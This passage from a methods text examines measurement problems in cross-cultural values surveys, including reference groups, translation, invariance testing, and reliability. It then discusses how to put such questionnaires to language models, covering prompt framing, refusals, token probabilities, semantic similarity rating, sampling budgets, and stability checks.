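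To test whether reference groups could explain the puzzle, the team recruited 27 Canadians who had taught English in Japan and 68 Japanese exchange students in Canada. Everyone completed the questionnaire three times: once in its usual form, once comparing themselves with most Japanese, and once comparing themselves with most North Americans. The team analyzed the 16 agreed items.

| People the participants compared themselves with | Independence | Interdependence |
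|---|---|---|
| Nobody in particular | Canadians higher | No significant difference |
| People from the other country | Canadians higher, by a larger margin | Japanese higher |
| People from their own country | No difference | Canadians higher |

The expected pattern appeared clearly only when participants compared themselves with people from the other country. The last row makes sense because these participants were unusual. A Japanese student who chooses to study in Canada may well be less interdependent than her friends at home.

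The participants could have been repeating stereotypes about the other country, so the final study never mentioned a comparison group. It combined earlier questionnaires from 679 Canadians of European descent, 485 Canadians of Asian descent and 551 Japanese students, of whom 124 had spent time in a Western country. Within Canada, those of European descent scored higher on independence and lower on interdependence than those of Asian descent. Japanese students who had spent time in a Western country differed from other Japanese students in the same way. But Canadians scored higher than Japanese students on both measures.

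A Canadian habit of giving high ratings could explain the higher scores on both scales. It would not explain why the difference between the two scales was no larger in one country than in the other, because the habit would cancel out in that difference. A better objection is that the Canadians of Asian descent were not specifically of Japanese descent, so a contrast within Canada need not appear between Canada and Japan. Ancestry also accounted for only about 4 per cent of the variation in independence among the Canadians.

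Yohtaro Takano and Eiko Osaka instead hold that the questionnaires are right and that the belief in Japanese collectivism is an outdated stereotype. Evidence from outside questionnaires is the best way to decide between these views, and it is mixed. *What Do Cross-National Comparisons of Personality Traits Tell Us?* found that behavioural and demographic indicators of countries' average conscientiousness correlated strongly with what people believed about each nation's character, but not with people's ratings of themselves. But *What’s wrong with the reference group effect in cross-cultural research?* used three large international datasets to show that people in richer countries rate their own social status higher, which would not be expected if people compared themselves only with their neighbours.

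This is good evidence that local comparison does not erase every real difference. But people can see from films and the news how rich other countries are, and they know much less about how highly foreigners value free evenings. Heine and colleagues think some questions depend less on comparison than others, and they never claimed that answers depend on comparison alone.

Scarcity can distort the ratings too. In earlier research, Kaiping Peng and colleagues found that Singaporean Chinese were more likely than Americans to value choosing their own goals, while Americans were more likely than Chinese to value humility. They suggested that people may value what they lack. If so, people in a country where most work sixty hours a week could rate personal time higher than people in a country where everyone goes home at four.

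### Translation and sampling

A translator can change the meaning of part of a questionnaire, as in the Swiss French version of the HVS. Changing one item affects one value, but changing an answer option could affect them all. Even a good translation may change how people answer. In a 2006 survey of students in 26 countries, Anne-Wil Harzing found more middle answers on English questionnaires and more extreme answers on questionnaires in the respondents' own language.

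Mean ratings can differ between two countries just because the samples contain different mixes of people. Suppose that in both countries, people under 40 give personal time a mean rating of 4.4 and older people give it 3.8. If 70 per cent of the first country's sample is under 40, its mean is 4.22. If only 40 per cent of the second country's sample is under 40, its mean is 4.04. Weighting both samples to the same age distribution removes this gap, but it can't correct for characteristics that nobody recorded.

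Random samples don't guarantee that respondents answer under the same conditions either. The first round of the European Social Survey used strict probability samples in each country. *Bringing Values Back In* (Davidov, Schmidt and Schwartz, 2008) reports that 86 per cent of respondents completed the values questions with the interviewer present, but almost everyone in Finland and Sweden, and half of the respondents in Norway, returned them by post. If people are more willing to admit that they want to be rich when no interviewer is present, Finns could appear to value wealth more than Danes for that reason alone.

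### Same structure, same loadings, same intercepts

When several items measure one value, some of these distortions leave traces in the data. Measurement invariance is the condition that the items relate to the underlying value in the same way in every group. Suppose people in countries A and B rate the importance of free evenings, free weekends and using all of their annual leave, on a scale where 6 is the highest. The usual model of each answer is

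answer = intercept + loading × underlying value + error.

The loading is how far the answer rises when the underlying value rises by one unit. The intercept is the expected answer from someone whose underlying value is zero. The researcher sets zero to be the average underlying value in country A. The table shows what could happen in country B if the loadings are the same in both countries.

| Item | Loading | Mean in A | Mean in B if people there value free time 0.5 more | Mean in B if people value it equally but one translation is off |
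|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free evenings | 1.0 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| Free weekends | 0.8 | 4.2 | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Annual leave | 0.6 | 3.8 | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| Average | | 4.0 | 4.4 | 4.2 |

In the last column, the translated item mentions the leave "to which you are entitled", and people rate it 0.6 higher because it sounds like a legal right. A researcher who looked only at the averages would report that people in B value free time more.

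Researchers distinguish three levels of invariance, each of which includes the conditions of the levels above it in this table:

| Level | What must be the same in both countries | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items measure which value | The structure of the values |
| Metric | The loadings | How the value relates to other things, such as age or voting |
| Scalar | The intercepts | The mean importance of the value |

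Configural invariance would fail if only well-paid people in B had annual leave, so that ratings of the third item correlated with ratings of wealth instead of with the other two items. Metric invariance would fail if the law closed every workplace in B at weekends, because ratings of free weekends would then depend little on how much a person values free time. The loading might be 0.1 instead of 0.8. Scalar invariance fails in the last column of the example, where the loadings are equal but one intercept differs.

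The standard test is multi-group confirmatory factor analysis, which fits the model to all the countries at once. The researcher first lets the loadings and intercepts differ between countries, and checks that the same assignment of items to values fits everywhere. Davidov and colleagues also require substantial loadings in every country and correlations below one between the values, because values that correlate perfectly aren't distinct. The researcher then forces the loadings to be equal across countries, then the intercepts as well, and checks after each step how much worse the model fits. A common rule, which Gordon Cheung and Roger Rensvold proposed in 2002, is that the comparative fit index (1 is perfect) should not drop by more than 0.01.

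With only three items measuring one value, overall fit can't test configural invariance, because the model has six unknowns to match three variances and three covariances and so always fits. The model can fail the later tests. Scalar invariance requires the gaps between the countries' item means to be proportional to the loadings. If the loadings are 1, 0.8 and 0.6, gaps of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 meet this condition, with a difference of 0.5 in the underlying value. No difference in the underlying value could produce gaps of 0, 0 and 0.6.

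A serious weakness of the test is that it can fail to distinguish a real difference in values from a response style or reference group that shifts all the items together. If everyone in B habitually rated things 0.4 higher, the gaps would be 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. These are close enough to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 that a modest sample might not reveal the problem, and if the three loadings were equal, no sample could. Passing the test therefore makes a comparison of means more credible but doesn't prove it right.

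Item 1 of the VSM can't be tested in this way on its own, because a model with one item has nothing to compare. Neither can most values in the new HVS, which have only one item each. Sommer and colleagues expect others to test the HVS for invariance once the data are available, but those tests will have to use broader values that combine several items.

### Tests of Schwartz's questionnaires

Davidov and colleagues tested the original HVS on 39,596 people surveyed in twenty countries in 2002 and 2003. They had to merge three pairs of neighbouring values, such as power and achievement, because the answers did not separate them. The resulting model had configural and metric invariance across all twenty countries, but scalar invariance only within subsets of them. Researchers could therefore use the survey to study whether older people in each country care more about tradition, but not to rank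 all twenty countries by the importance of tradition.

Later questionnaires have done better. In *The Cross-National Invariance Properties of a New Scale* (2014), Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues tested a forerunner of the PVQ-RR in eight countries. Configural and metric invariance held for almost all of the nineteen values, and scalar invariance held for ten of them in nearly all the countries. Having more items per value also makes a faulty item easier to identify.

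In a much larger test, Schwartz and Cieciuch examined the PVQ-RR's reliability and the circular structure of the values, as well as invariance, in 49 cultural groups. Besides the fifteen values mentioned earlier, the questionnaire reliably measured two others in most groups. But good reliability in every group does not make the groups' means comparable. In the example above, the three items on free time could be equally consistent in A and B even if the average in B was 0.2 too high.

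The usual measure of this consistency is Cronbach's alpha. For *k* standardized items with an average correlation of *r*, it equals *kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), so it rises with the number of items and with how strongly they correlate. Researchers often want an alpha of at least 0.70. In *A Twenty-First Century Assessment of Values Across the Global Workforce*, Ralston, Egri and colleagues (2011) reviewed earlier results for the SVS. Across 212 samples, alpha ranged from 0.61 for tradition to 0.75 for universalism and averaged 0.68 over the ten values.

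Such averages can hide poor results in particular countries. In general population samples, alpha for tradition was only 0.41 in France and 0.52 in Switzerland. With a reliability of 0.41, a true correlation of 0.50 between tradition and churchgoing would appear as about 0.32, even if churchgoing were measured perfectly. A researcher might then conclude that tradition matters less for churchgoing in France than elsewhere, when the scale was only less reliable there. Ralston's team noted that Schwartz and his colleagues had often published only pooled reliabilities, and set out to report them separately for each of 50 societies.

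### The dispute over the World Values Survey

Welzel's index of emancipative values combines twelve WVS questions about independence in children, gender equality, personal choices such as divorce and abortion, and having a say in public life. In 2016 José Alemán and Dwayne Woods tested this index and the two axes of the Inglehart–Welzel map, and concluded that the measures were comparable only among a small number of rich democracies. In 2018 Boris Sokolov argued that the index used the wrong measurement model and that its twelve questions did not form one comparable scale across countries.

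In 2016, Welzel and Inglehart replied to Alemán and Woods that the items don't have to correlate within each country. They see the index as a sum of people's support for different freedoms, much as a price index combines the prices of different goods and is useful even if bread and petrol prices don't rise together.

In *Non-invariance? An Overstated Problem With Misconceived Causes* (2021), Welzel and three colleagues added an arithmetic argument. Invariance tests depend on correlations between items, which shrink when nearly everyone gives the same answer. For example, two yes-or-no questions might ask whether religion is very important and whether one believes in God. The highest possible correlation between the answers is 0.82 in a country where 50 per cent say yes to one and 60 per cent to the other, but only 0.30 where 90 and 99 per cent say yes, even if everyone understands both questions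 in the same way. Failing the test therefore does not show that people understood the questions differently. Welzel and his colleagues also found that failures of invariance made little difference to how well country averages correlated with other national characteristics.

Bart Meuleman and colleagues defended the tests in a 2023 reply. The argument from arithmetic is sound, and researchers should not treat every failed test as proof of misunderstanding. The correlations with national characteristics are weaker support for comparing means. Suppose that an index without bias would correlate at 0.80 with a measure of democracy, and that unrelated bias then shifts countries up or down, typically by half a standard deviation. The correlation would fall only to 0.72. The index would still look valid, but many pairs of countries close together in the ranking would be in the wrong order. If the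 bias depended on wealth or education, the correlation could even rise. Such correlations support broad statements about many countries much better than a claim that Spain is more emancipative than Italy.

### When a scale works only between countries

Part of this dispute is about whether a scale should work for individuals. A scale can be excellent for comparing countries even if it is useless for comparing people within a country. Suppose four items each have a variance of 1, of which 0.04 comes from differences between countries and 0.96 from differences between people within them. The country differences are perfectly correlated across the items, perhaps because richer countries score higher on all four, while the differences between people within a country are uncorrelated.

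Across individuals, any two of these items correlate at 0.04, and alpha is 0.14. But averaging the answers of 400 people in each country reduces the variance due to individual differences from 0.96 to 0.0024, so the country means of any two items correlate at 0.94 and alpha rises to 0.98.

A high alpha between countries does not show that someone who scores high on one item is likely to score high on the others, or that she resembles her country's average. It also does not prove that the scale measures values, because a national response style would raise all four item means together.

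Hofstede always intended the VSM for comparing societies, so poor consistency between individuals would not count against it. Paul Spector and colleagues criticized the 1994 version after a study in 23 countries. According to Gerlach and Eriksson, Hofstede did not use that defense in 2002 but instead replied that the country scores were well established as valid, so the scales must be reliable too. He added that badly matched samples might explain the poor results. Spector and Cary Cooper then controlled for the samples' demographics, but the results did not improve.

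Gerlach and Eriksson tested three of the six scales in the 2013 version by comparing countries, which is what the scales are meant for. They used data from 22,863 people, mostly students, in 57 countries. The average correlations in the table follow from the formula for alpha. The last two rows compare the new country scores with Hofstede's published scores and with scores that Vas Taras and colleagues compiled from studies done between 2000 and 2010.

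| | Individualism | Power distance | Indulgence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha between countries | 0.04 | −0.71 | 0.31 |
| Average correlation between the four items | 0.01 | −0.12 | 0.10 |
| Alpha, female students aged 18 to 28 only | 0.13 | −0.34 | 0.37 |
| Correlation with Hofstede's scores | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| Correlation with Taras's scores | 0.41 | 0.14 | No scores |

Four items need an average correlation of about 0.37 to reach an alpha of 0.70, and none of the scales came close. The negative alpha for power distance means its items tended to be negatively correlated with each other. *Perceptions of the appropriate response to norm violation in 57 societies*, the main study from the same survey, left out all three scales because of their poor consistency.

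These alphas were calculated from country means, so they can't be dismissed because the indices describe countries. The subsample of young female students also partly provides the matching that Hofstede wanted. The samples seem sound, since their scores on a different measure, the WVS autonomy index, correlated at 0.65 with those of representative samples in 46 countries. Treating each index as a sum of unrelated parts, as Welzel and Inglehart do with theirs, doesn't help, because such an index depends entirely on agreement with outside evidence, which was weak here. Cultural change since the IBM surveys could explain the weak agreement with Hofstede's scores, but not the poor consistency.

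The item on personal time did especially badly. Heine and colleagues report that a similar item was the strongest marker of individualism in Hofstede's IBM data, with a loading of 0.86. In the new data, countries that rated personal time as more important scored slightly lower on Hofstede's individualism (a correlation of −0.20, which could be due to chance). Heine's team suggested that IBM's employees had a common standard because they shared a workplace culture. Students in 57 countries have no such shared standard, which may explain the different result. A high rating of personal time is therefore not good evidence that a country is individualist.

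### Possible remedies

Researchers sometimes drop the item or country that causes the problem. In the example with countries A and B, dropping the item on annual leave removes the false difference, but the remaining items then cover only evenings and weekends. Dropping a country removes the comparisons researchers wanted to make with it.

Approximate invariance, which Bengt Muthén and Tihomir Asparouhov developed, allows small differences between countries instead of requiring exact equality. The method is Bayesian, and the researcher specifies in advance how far intercepts may differ. If the allowed differences have a variance of 0.01, about 95 per cent of them should lie within 0.2 points of zero, so the gap of 0.6 on annual leave would still stand out. When researchers reanalysed the eight-country data in this way, all nineteen values passed, compared with ten under the exact test. Researchers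 must judge how much difference to allow, though, and small differences in the same direction can still bias a country's mean. If all three intercepts in B were 0.1 too high, its mean would also be 0.1 too high.

Alignment, also by Asparouhov and Muthén, estimates the difference in underlying values that leaves the simplest pattern of unequal items. It roughly minimizes the sum of the square roots of the discrepancies, which favors a few large discrepancies over many moderate ones. In the example, if A and B are assumed to value free time equally, one discrepancy of 0.6 remains and the sum is 0.77. If B is assumed to value it 0.2 more, discrepancies of 0.20, 0.16 and 0.48 remain and the sum is 1.54. Alignment therefore correctly estimates that A and B value free time equally. But if the translator had exaggerated two of the three items in proportion to their loadings, alignment would have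 wrongly treated those two as accurate and the third as discrepant. Asparouhov and Muthén suggest that the method is safe when no more than about a quarter of the loadings and intercepts differ.

Both methods need several items per value, and neither can detect a bias that shifts the ratings on all the items together. Anchoring vignettes can help with both problems. Respondents rate themselves and one or more hypothetical people, whose descriptions are the same in every country. For example, a vignette could describe Anna, who turns down about half the overtime she is offered so she can be at home, and ask how important personal time is to her. If a woman in country A rates herself 5 and Anna 4, and a man in country B rates himself 4 and Anna 3, both place themselves above Anna, so the difference between their self-ratings seems to come from how they use the scale.

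In surveys that Gary King and colleagues reported in 2004, people in China rated their own say in government higher than people in Mexico did. But about 40 per cent of the Chinese respondents rated their say below that of a fictional person, described in a vignette, who had none. After the researchers used the vignettes to adjust the ratings, Mexico's were higher than China's.

The method assumes that people judge themselves and the described person by the same standard, and that respondents everywhere understand the description in the same way. Both assumptions are harder to defend for values than for political influence. Suppose Anna turns down overtime half the time. In a country where hardly anyone refuses overtime, her behaviour would suggest that she cares about her personal life more than almost anything else. Where most people refuse it, her behaviour would suggest that she needs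 the money or doesn't much mind staying late. The two groups would rate Anna differently because they had drawn different conclusions about her, so using those ratings to correct their ratings of themselves would add an error instead of removing one.

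## Putting the questions to a language model

A person can answer item 1 of the VSM by thinking about their own home and evenings. A language model has neither, so a researcher must first decide whose answer to ask for: the model's own, an average person's, or that of a person described in the prompt.

### Three kinds of respondent

The same item looks different in each form:

| Respondent | Wording | What an answer of 1 means |
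|---|---|---|
| The model | "how important would it be to you to have sufficient time…", with no role | The model presents personal time as being of utmost importance to it |
| An average person | "For an average Japanese, having sufficient time for personal or home life is", then the five options | The model estimates that a typical Japanese person finds it of utmost importance |
| A persona | "You are an average person from Japan answering a survey question", then the question | In this role, the model rates it as being of utmost importance |

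The first form suits a company that wants to know what its careers chatbot will convey to users who have said nothing about themselves. *Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models* used nearly this form in 2023, putting the VSM questions to models without telling them to act as anyone. The study also had to fill in the questionnaire's section on the respondent, so it entered the gender as "nongender" and the age as "not applicable", and assumed that a model has the nationality that goes with the language of the prompt. GPT-4 therefore counted as American when it answered in English and as Chinese when it answered in Chinese. Assigning a nationality this way treats the model's own answers as those of a persona it was never given.

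The second form comes from Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Cross-Cultural Alignment between ChatGPT and Human Societies*. They changed the VSM's questions from the second person to the third to avoid attributing an identity to ChatGPT. Asked about an average Japanese person, ChatGPT rated the importance of personal time 1 in English and 3 in Japanese. Part of this gap may come from the translation, because the third option in Japanese says only that people attach importance to the item, with no word for "moderate".

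An answer about an average person is an estimate of a fact, so it can be wrong. ChatGPT's English reply justified its rating of 1 by presenting *ikigai* as a Japanese concept of work–life balance, although the word means a reason for living. This kind of question also calls for one typical answer, so getting the same rating every time doesn't show that a model treats all Japanese people as alike. To find out whether it does, a researcher would have to ask it what share of people in Japan would choose each option.

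Two studies from December 2025, *The American Ghost in the Machine* and *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, used the third form. Even their prompt that names no country begins "You are an average person answering a survey question", so neither study collected a model's own answers. They found that most models resemble the United States by default, but this finding describes the person a model plays when the prompt names no country.

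The two studies also mixed the second and third forms. In English, item 1 lost "to you" but still refers to "your" personal or home life, while the Chinese version kept "to you". The change to "the average person" applied only to items 11 to 19, and the persona stayed in place. A model in the role of an average person from Japan therefore had to rate how important free time is to "the average person", who might live in Japan or anywhere else. The individualism index uses only items about an ideal job, so it describes the persona's own ratings, while the indulgence index uses only reworded items, so it describes the persona's beliefs about people in general.

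"An average person from Japan" also describes a single person, and only vaguely, so fifty requests don't amount to a sample of fifty Japanese people. In *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025) instead built each simulated shopper from the known attributes of a real survey participant, such as age, gender and income. The answers can then vary because the described people differ, but that variation isn't necessarily accurate. The models reproduced the human patterns for age and income fairly well, but those for gender and region less well.

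### When the item presupposes a life

Item 1 assumes that the respondent has a home life, and the instruction to disregard one's present job assumes that the respondent has a job. Other VSM items are about the respondent's health, nervousness and national pride. A researcher can reword such items, give the model a persona, or accept a refusal and record the answer as missing.

*On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* adapted the World Values Survey for models by replacing "your life" with "human life" and leaving out questions about income, health and personal experience, which models would probably refuse. It also dropped questions that were not in all its language versions, which left 143 prompts. The human respondents had rated the importance of family in their own lives, so the new wording asks the model a different question. A man who hasn't spoken to his parents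 for twenty years can still think that family is very important in human life.

A persona supplies the job and family that the model lacks, so the researcher can keep the original question. But the answers no longer show what the model conveys by default, and the model has to fill in any details the description leaves out. For example, an average person from Iran might have three small children or none, and that could change the rating of personal time.

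Giving the model a persona doesn't rule out refusals either. In *Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models*, a version of Llama 2 tuned for English chat gave no answer about national pride in the role of someone from China or an Arab country, and answered "not very proud" for the United States. A version tuned for Chinese chat answered "very proud" for all of them. Recording the refusals as missing is honest, but the gaps fall on particular items and countries instead of being spread at random. A missing item can also leave a whole index without a result. National pride is one of the four items in the long-term orientation index, and the study has no result on that index for Llama 2 in these roles, presumably because of the refusals.

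Researchers avoid gaps in their data in several ways, each of which hides something about how models respond. Cao and colleagues repeated a question until ChatGPT gave an explicit answer. Under this procedure, a model that refuses nine times and then answers 2 gets the same score as one that answers 2 at once. *The American Ghost in the Machine* dropped Gemini because preliminary tests produced many unrelated replies, so its results cover only models that follow the format. Its prompts also tell the model not to give reasons, which excludes any remark that the model has no home life.

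In *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025) keep unusable replies but divide each one equally among all the options. This leaves the most popular answer unchanged but moves the mean towards the middle of the scale. Suppose a model answers item 1 ten times, with six 1s and four refusals. The mean of the actual answers is 1.0. If each refusal is divided equally, it counts as an average answer of 3, and the mean rises to 1.8. In the VSM formula, that increase lowers the individualism score by 28 points.

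When asking a model for its own answer, it seems best to keep the original wording, allow refusals, and report the number of refusals for each item. A reply such as "I have no personal life, but most people would choose 2" needs its own category, because the 2 is an estimate of how other people would answer.

### A number, or the probabilities behind it

The simplest way to read an answer is to ask for a number and find it in the reply. Repeating the request gives a distribution of answers, but a few samples can miss the less likely ones. If a model gives one option a probability of 90 per cent and another 10 per cent, five samples at temperature 1 will miss the second option 59 per cent of the time. At temperature 0.7, Shen and colleagues put the chance of missing it at 81 per cent.

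Token probabilities avoid this problem. The researcher looks up the probability the model gives each valid option as the first token of its reply, then rescales these probabilities to add up to one. A single request gives the whole distribution. However, many commercial models don't provide all the probabilities, and the researcher must look up the right tokens. "A" and "A" with a space before it are different tokens, and some models put most of their probability on the second. Shen and colleagues found that the choice between the two sets of tokens could change the preferred answer on more than half of the questions.

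Rescaling also discards the probability of every token that isn't an answer option. Suppose a model would begin its reply to item 1 with a word such as "As" or "Having" 98 per cent of the time, with the digit 1 1.2 per cent of the time, and with the digit 2 0.8 per cent of the time. The method reports 60 per cent for 1 and 40 per cent for 2, although the model would hardly ever start with a digit. If the model writes a sentence first, it may well give a different number. Shen and colleagues cite two 2024 studies, one led by Xinpeng Wang and one by Chenyang Lyu, which found that next-token probabilities can disagree with the answer a model writes out. When they do, the written answer is the better record of what users would see.

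A third method scores the whole answer, for example "A. Strongly agree" instead of "A". It uses perplexity, which is lower when the model assigns higher probabilities to the tokens in a text. Each option's share is proportional to the geometric mean of its token probabilities, which is one divided by its perplexity. Suppose the first token has a probability of 0.5 in one answer and 0.3 in another, and each answer continues with two tokens that each have a probability of 0.9. The geometric means are 0.74 and 0.62, so the shares are 54 and 46 per cent. The first tokens alone would have given 62.5 and 37.5 per cent.

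Shen and colleagues compared the three methods on 206 questions from the World Values Survey. They tested models with 3 to 72 billion parameters from the Bloomz, Falcon, Mistral, Llama and Qwen families, and drew ten written answers per prompt at temperature 1. The prompts came in three styles: a plain one, one that started the model's reply with "Certainly! I would select option", and one that first showed a solved question about which animal lives in water. They then checked how often the preferred answer changed between styles and how far the distribution of answers moved.

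All three methods gave unstable results, though less so with larger models. Results from the perplexity method changed least on average. Neither written answers nor token probabilities were consistently better, although earlier work on other kinds of questions had favoured written answers.

This isn't a strong reason to prefer perplexity, because averaging over tokens can pull the options' probabilities closer together, as the example shows, and flatter distributions tend to change less. Shen and colleagues note that a method that gave every option the same probability would be perfectly stable but uninformative. They also tested whether naming a country changed the answers. For several models, including the 70-billion-parameter Llama, it changed the written answers less than the probabilities, so a researcher who samples only a few written answers might conclude that a persona had no effect.

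### Reasoning before the number

A researcher can also ask a model for its reasons before its rating. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* had models either reply with only a number or justify their answer step by step and then give the number. It argues for the second format on the grounds that people mostly use chatbots for longer texts. The format also affects how closely models agree with survey data.

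When a model reasons before answering, its rating is harder to extract automatically, because it may consider a 1 and a 3 before settling on 2. The probabilities of the digits also depend on the reasoning, so the researcher has to sample the reasoning many times to see how much the ratings vary. The reasoning is still useful because it can show that a model has switched from giving its own answer to estimating what most people would say.

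### From free text to a rating

Researchers can also let the model answer in its own words and convert the text into a rating afterwards. Maier and colleagues do this with a method they call semantic similarity rating. They write one reference sentence for each point of the scale. An embedding model then turns the answer and each reference sentence into long lists of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists match, and it equals 1 when they point in exactly the same direction.

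Suppose a model answers item 1 with "I'd want most of my evenings free, though I could work late now and then." The researcher compares that answer with five reference sentences, from "Nothing about a job matters more to me than time for my personal life" to "I don't care whether a job leaves me time for my personal life." The similarities below are invented.

| Answer | Similarity | Minus the lowest | Share (%) | Share without subtracting (%) |
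|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, of utmost importance | 0.62 | 0.12 | 30 | 21 |
| 2, very important | 0.66 | 0.16 | 40 | 23 |
| 3, of moderate importance | 0.60 | 0.10 | 25 | 21 |
| 4, of little importance | 0.52 | 0.02 | 5 | 18 |
| 5, of very little or no importance | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0 | 17 |

The last column shows why the method subtracts the lowest similarity. All five sentences are about the same topic, so even opposite opinions have fairly similar embeddings, and without the subtraction the distribution would be almost flat. Maier and colleagues repeat the calculation with six sets of reference sentences and average the results.

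They tested the method on 57 American surveys about new personal care products, in which 9,300 people had rated how likely they were to buy a product. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash simulated the participants. The table compares three ways of getting ratings from the models. The ranking columns show how well the products' average ratings from the simulated shoppers correlated with those from real people, as a percentage of the correlation expected from a repeat survey of real people. The distribution columns show how closely the spread of the simulated answers matched the spread of the real ones, where 1 is a perfect match.

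| Method | Ranking, GPT-4o | Ranking, Gemini | Distribution, GPT-4o | Distribution, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number only | about 80% | about 80% | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| Free text, then a number from the same model | 85% | 90% | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Free text, then semantic similarity | 90% | about 90% | 0.88 | 0.80 |

When the models could reply only with a number, they mostly chose 3 and almost never 1 or 5, while real people mostly chose 4 or 5. Prompts that encouraged higher ratings made the distributions somewhat more realistic, but the models then became worse at telling popular products from unpopular ones.

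These results are impressive, but they probably overstate how well the method works. Maier and colleagues adjusted the reference sentences by hand for the same 57 surveys that produced the results, and they work for a consultancy and for Colgate-Palmolive, which could both profit from simulated shoppers. They tested only one other question, about how relevant a product idea was, using new reference sentences. Semantic similarity still produced the more realistic distribution (0.81 against 0.62), but asking the same model for a number gave the better ranking (91 per cent against 82).

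A realistic distribution can also be misleading. Without the personas, Gemini's distributions matched the human ones even better, at 0.91, but its ranking score fell from 92 to 50 per cent. Nearly all the products had similar human ratings, so a model could match the distributions by rating everything highly.

The method can also show disagreement about values where there is none. In the invented example, a single reply produces a distribution with a standard deviation of 0.86. If a thousand personas all gave that same reply, they would appear to disagree about personal time roughly as much as real people might. Anyone who uses the method to study disagreement should therefore check how much the texts differ. A sensible use is to collect free text for a few items alongside ordinary ratings, and look into the items where the two give different results.

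### One conversation or many

People who fill in the VSM see the ten items about jobs together, and may adjust their rating of personal time when they reach the item on secure employment. A researcher can imitate this by giving a model the whole questionnaire in one conversation, or can start a new conversation for each item.

*On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* kept the whole questionnaire in one conversation and treated each conversation as a respondent. This is necessary for studying how answers relate, such as whether conversations that rate personal time highly also rate secure employment highly. If each question is asked in a separate conversation, there is no basis for pairing an answer to one question with an answer to another. *The American Ghost in the Machine* refers to 50 "surveys" per population, but it made a separate call for every question, so each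 survey appears to be 24 unconnected answers.

The disadvantage of one long conversation is that earlier text can influence later answers. Cao and colleagues asked ChatGPT how important interesting work is to an average Chinese person, and then added different information to the conversation. The score was 1.5 at first, 2.5 after a correct description of Chinese culture, 1.0 after an incorrect one and 3.5 after irrelevant text. They conclude that ChatGPT keeps to its opinion when the added text is irrelevant, but the score changed most in that case. This result comes from a single item and an early model, so the size of the effect may differ for other items and models. It is still a good reason to ask questions, such as those about one's boss and personal time, in separate conversations unless the study design requires a single one.

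Separate conversations are enough for most purposes. The VSM indices use only the mean answer to each item. Average centred scores don't require matched answers either, because the average of the differences equals the difference between the averages.

### Settings, parsing and records

Temperature 1 is a good default for sampling, because the answers then follow the model's own probabilities. The two VSM studies used the maximum temperature, which differs between models. In 2025, Anthropic's interface accepted temperatures up to 1 and OpenAI's up to 2. Some reasoning models don't let users set the temperature, and a study that includes them should report this instead of implying that all its models had the same setting.

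The researcher should also fix the number of repeats in advance and use the same number for every item. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) put 15 questions from the World Values Survey to GPT-4o at least ten times each. They averaged the ratings, took the most common answer to multiple-choice questions, and settled ties with one more query. This was adequate for showing users of a writing assistant that an AI might have values. In a study of the model itself, a tie would be a result worth reporting, and settling it with another query would hide it.

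Parsing rules turn replies into data, and the researcher should write them before seeing the results. The rules have to cover replies such as "1 or 2", "very important" without a number, and "4/5", which could mean a range or four out of five. On a scale where 5 means utmost importance, a reply of "1, of utmost importance" contradicts itself. It should count as unusable, because recording either number would be a guess. Two people can code a hundred replies by hand to check that the rules work.

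The records should include every raw reply, the full prompt, the settings, the date and the exact version of the model. A name such as "GPT-4" isn't enough, because companies have released several versions under the same name and eventually withdraw them. Nobody can now repeat Cao and colleagues' study on the ChatGPT of early 2023, but others can still check the scoring against the published replies.

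### A budget

Suppose a researcher wants a model's own answers to the 24 VSM items that go into the indices. She uses both directions of the scale and five wordings of each question, because models can react to both, and draws ten samples of each version:

24 items × 2 directions × 5 wordings × 10 samples = 2,400 requests.

This gives 100 answers per item. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* found that one measure of the gap between a model and a population needed about 100 samples to stabilize, and another needed several hundred. Most of the earlier studies it reviewed drew between one and ten samples.

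At roughly 100 tokens per prompt, the 2,400 requests contain about 240,000 input tokens, which cost little with most models. If the model writes 300 tokens of reasoning each time, it produces another 720,000 output tokens, which usually cost more than input tokens. Keeping all 24 items in one conversation raises the input to about 3 million tokens, before counting the replies, because each request has to include the earlier questions again. Using a version for each of six countries and one without a country, as *The American Ghost in the Machine* did, would multiply the requests by seven, to 16,800.

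If there is money for more requests, it's usually better to add wordings than samples. Suppose that individual answers to item 1 have a standard deviation of 0.8, and that changing the wording typically shifts the mean by 0.3. With the design above, the standard error of the item's mean is 0.16. Doubling the samples to twenty takes another 2,400 requests and reduces it only to 0.15, because more samples don't reduce the error that comes from using only five wordings. Using ten wordings with five samples each reduces it to 0.12 with the same 2,400 requests as the original design.

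## Testing whether a model's ratings are stable

Suppose a model's mean rating of personal time is 4.4, recoded so that 5 is the highest. The researcher then renumbers the options so that 5 instead of 1 stands for "of utmost importance", asks again, and gets 4.0. The question means the same as before, but the model now appears 14 points less individualist on the VSM, a gap as large as the one between the two countries in the earlier example. Before comparing a model with anyone, a researcher needs to know how much its ratings change when the question is presented differently but means the same thing.

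### Changes that should not matter

At least seven kinds of change should leave a rating roughly where it was.

| Change | A version of item 1 to compare with the original |
|---|---|
| Order of the options | List "of very little or no importance" first, with each option keeping its number |
| Labels | Use the letters A to E instead of the numbers 1 to 5 |
| Direction of the numbers | Let 5 stand for "of utmost importance" |
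| Paraphrase | Ask how much it would matter to have enough time for one's personal or home life |
| Tone | Add a friendly sentence before the question |
| Language | Ask in German |
| Preceding conversation | Ask after several exchanges about cooking |

To test whether a change to a question affects a model's ratings, the researcher keeps everything else the same, collects an equal number of answers to each version and compares the means. If single answers have a standard deviation of 0.8, the difference between two means of 20 answers each has a standard error of 0.25, so chance could easily produce a gap of 0.4. With 100 answers each, the standard error is 0.11, and chance would rarely produce the same gap.

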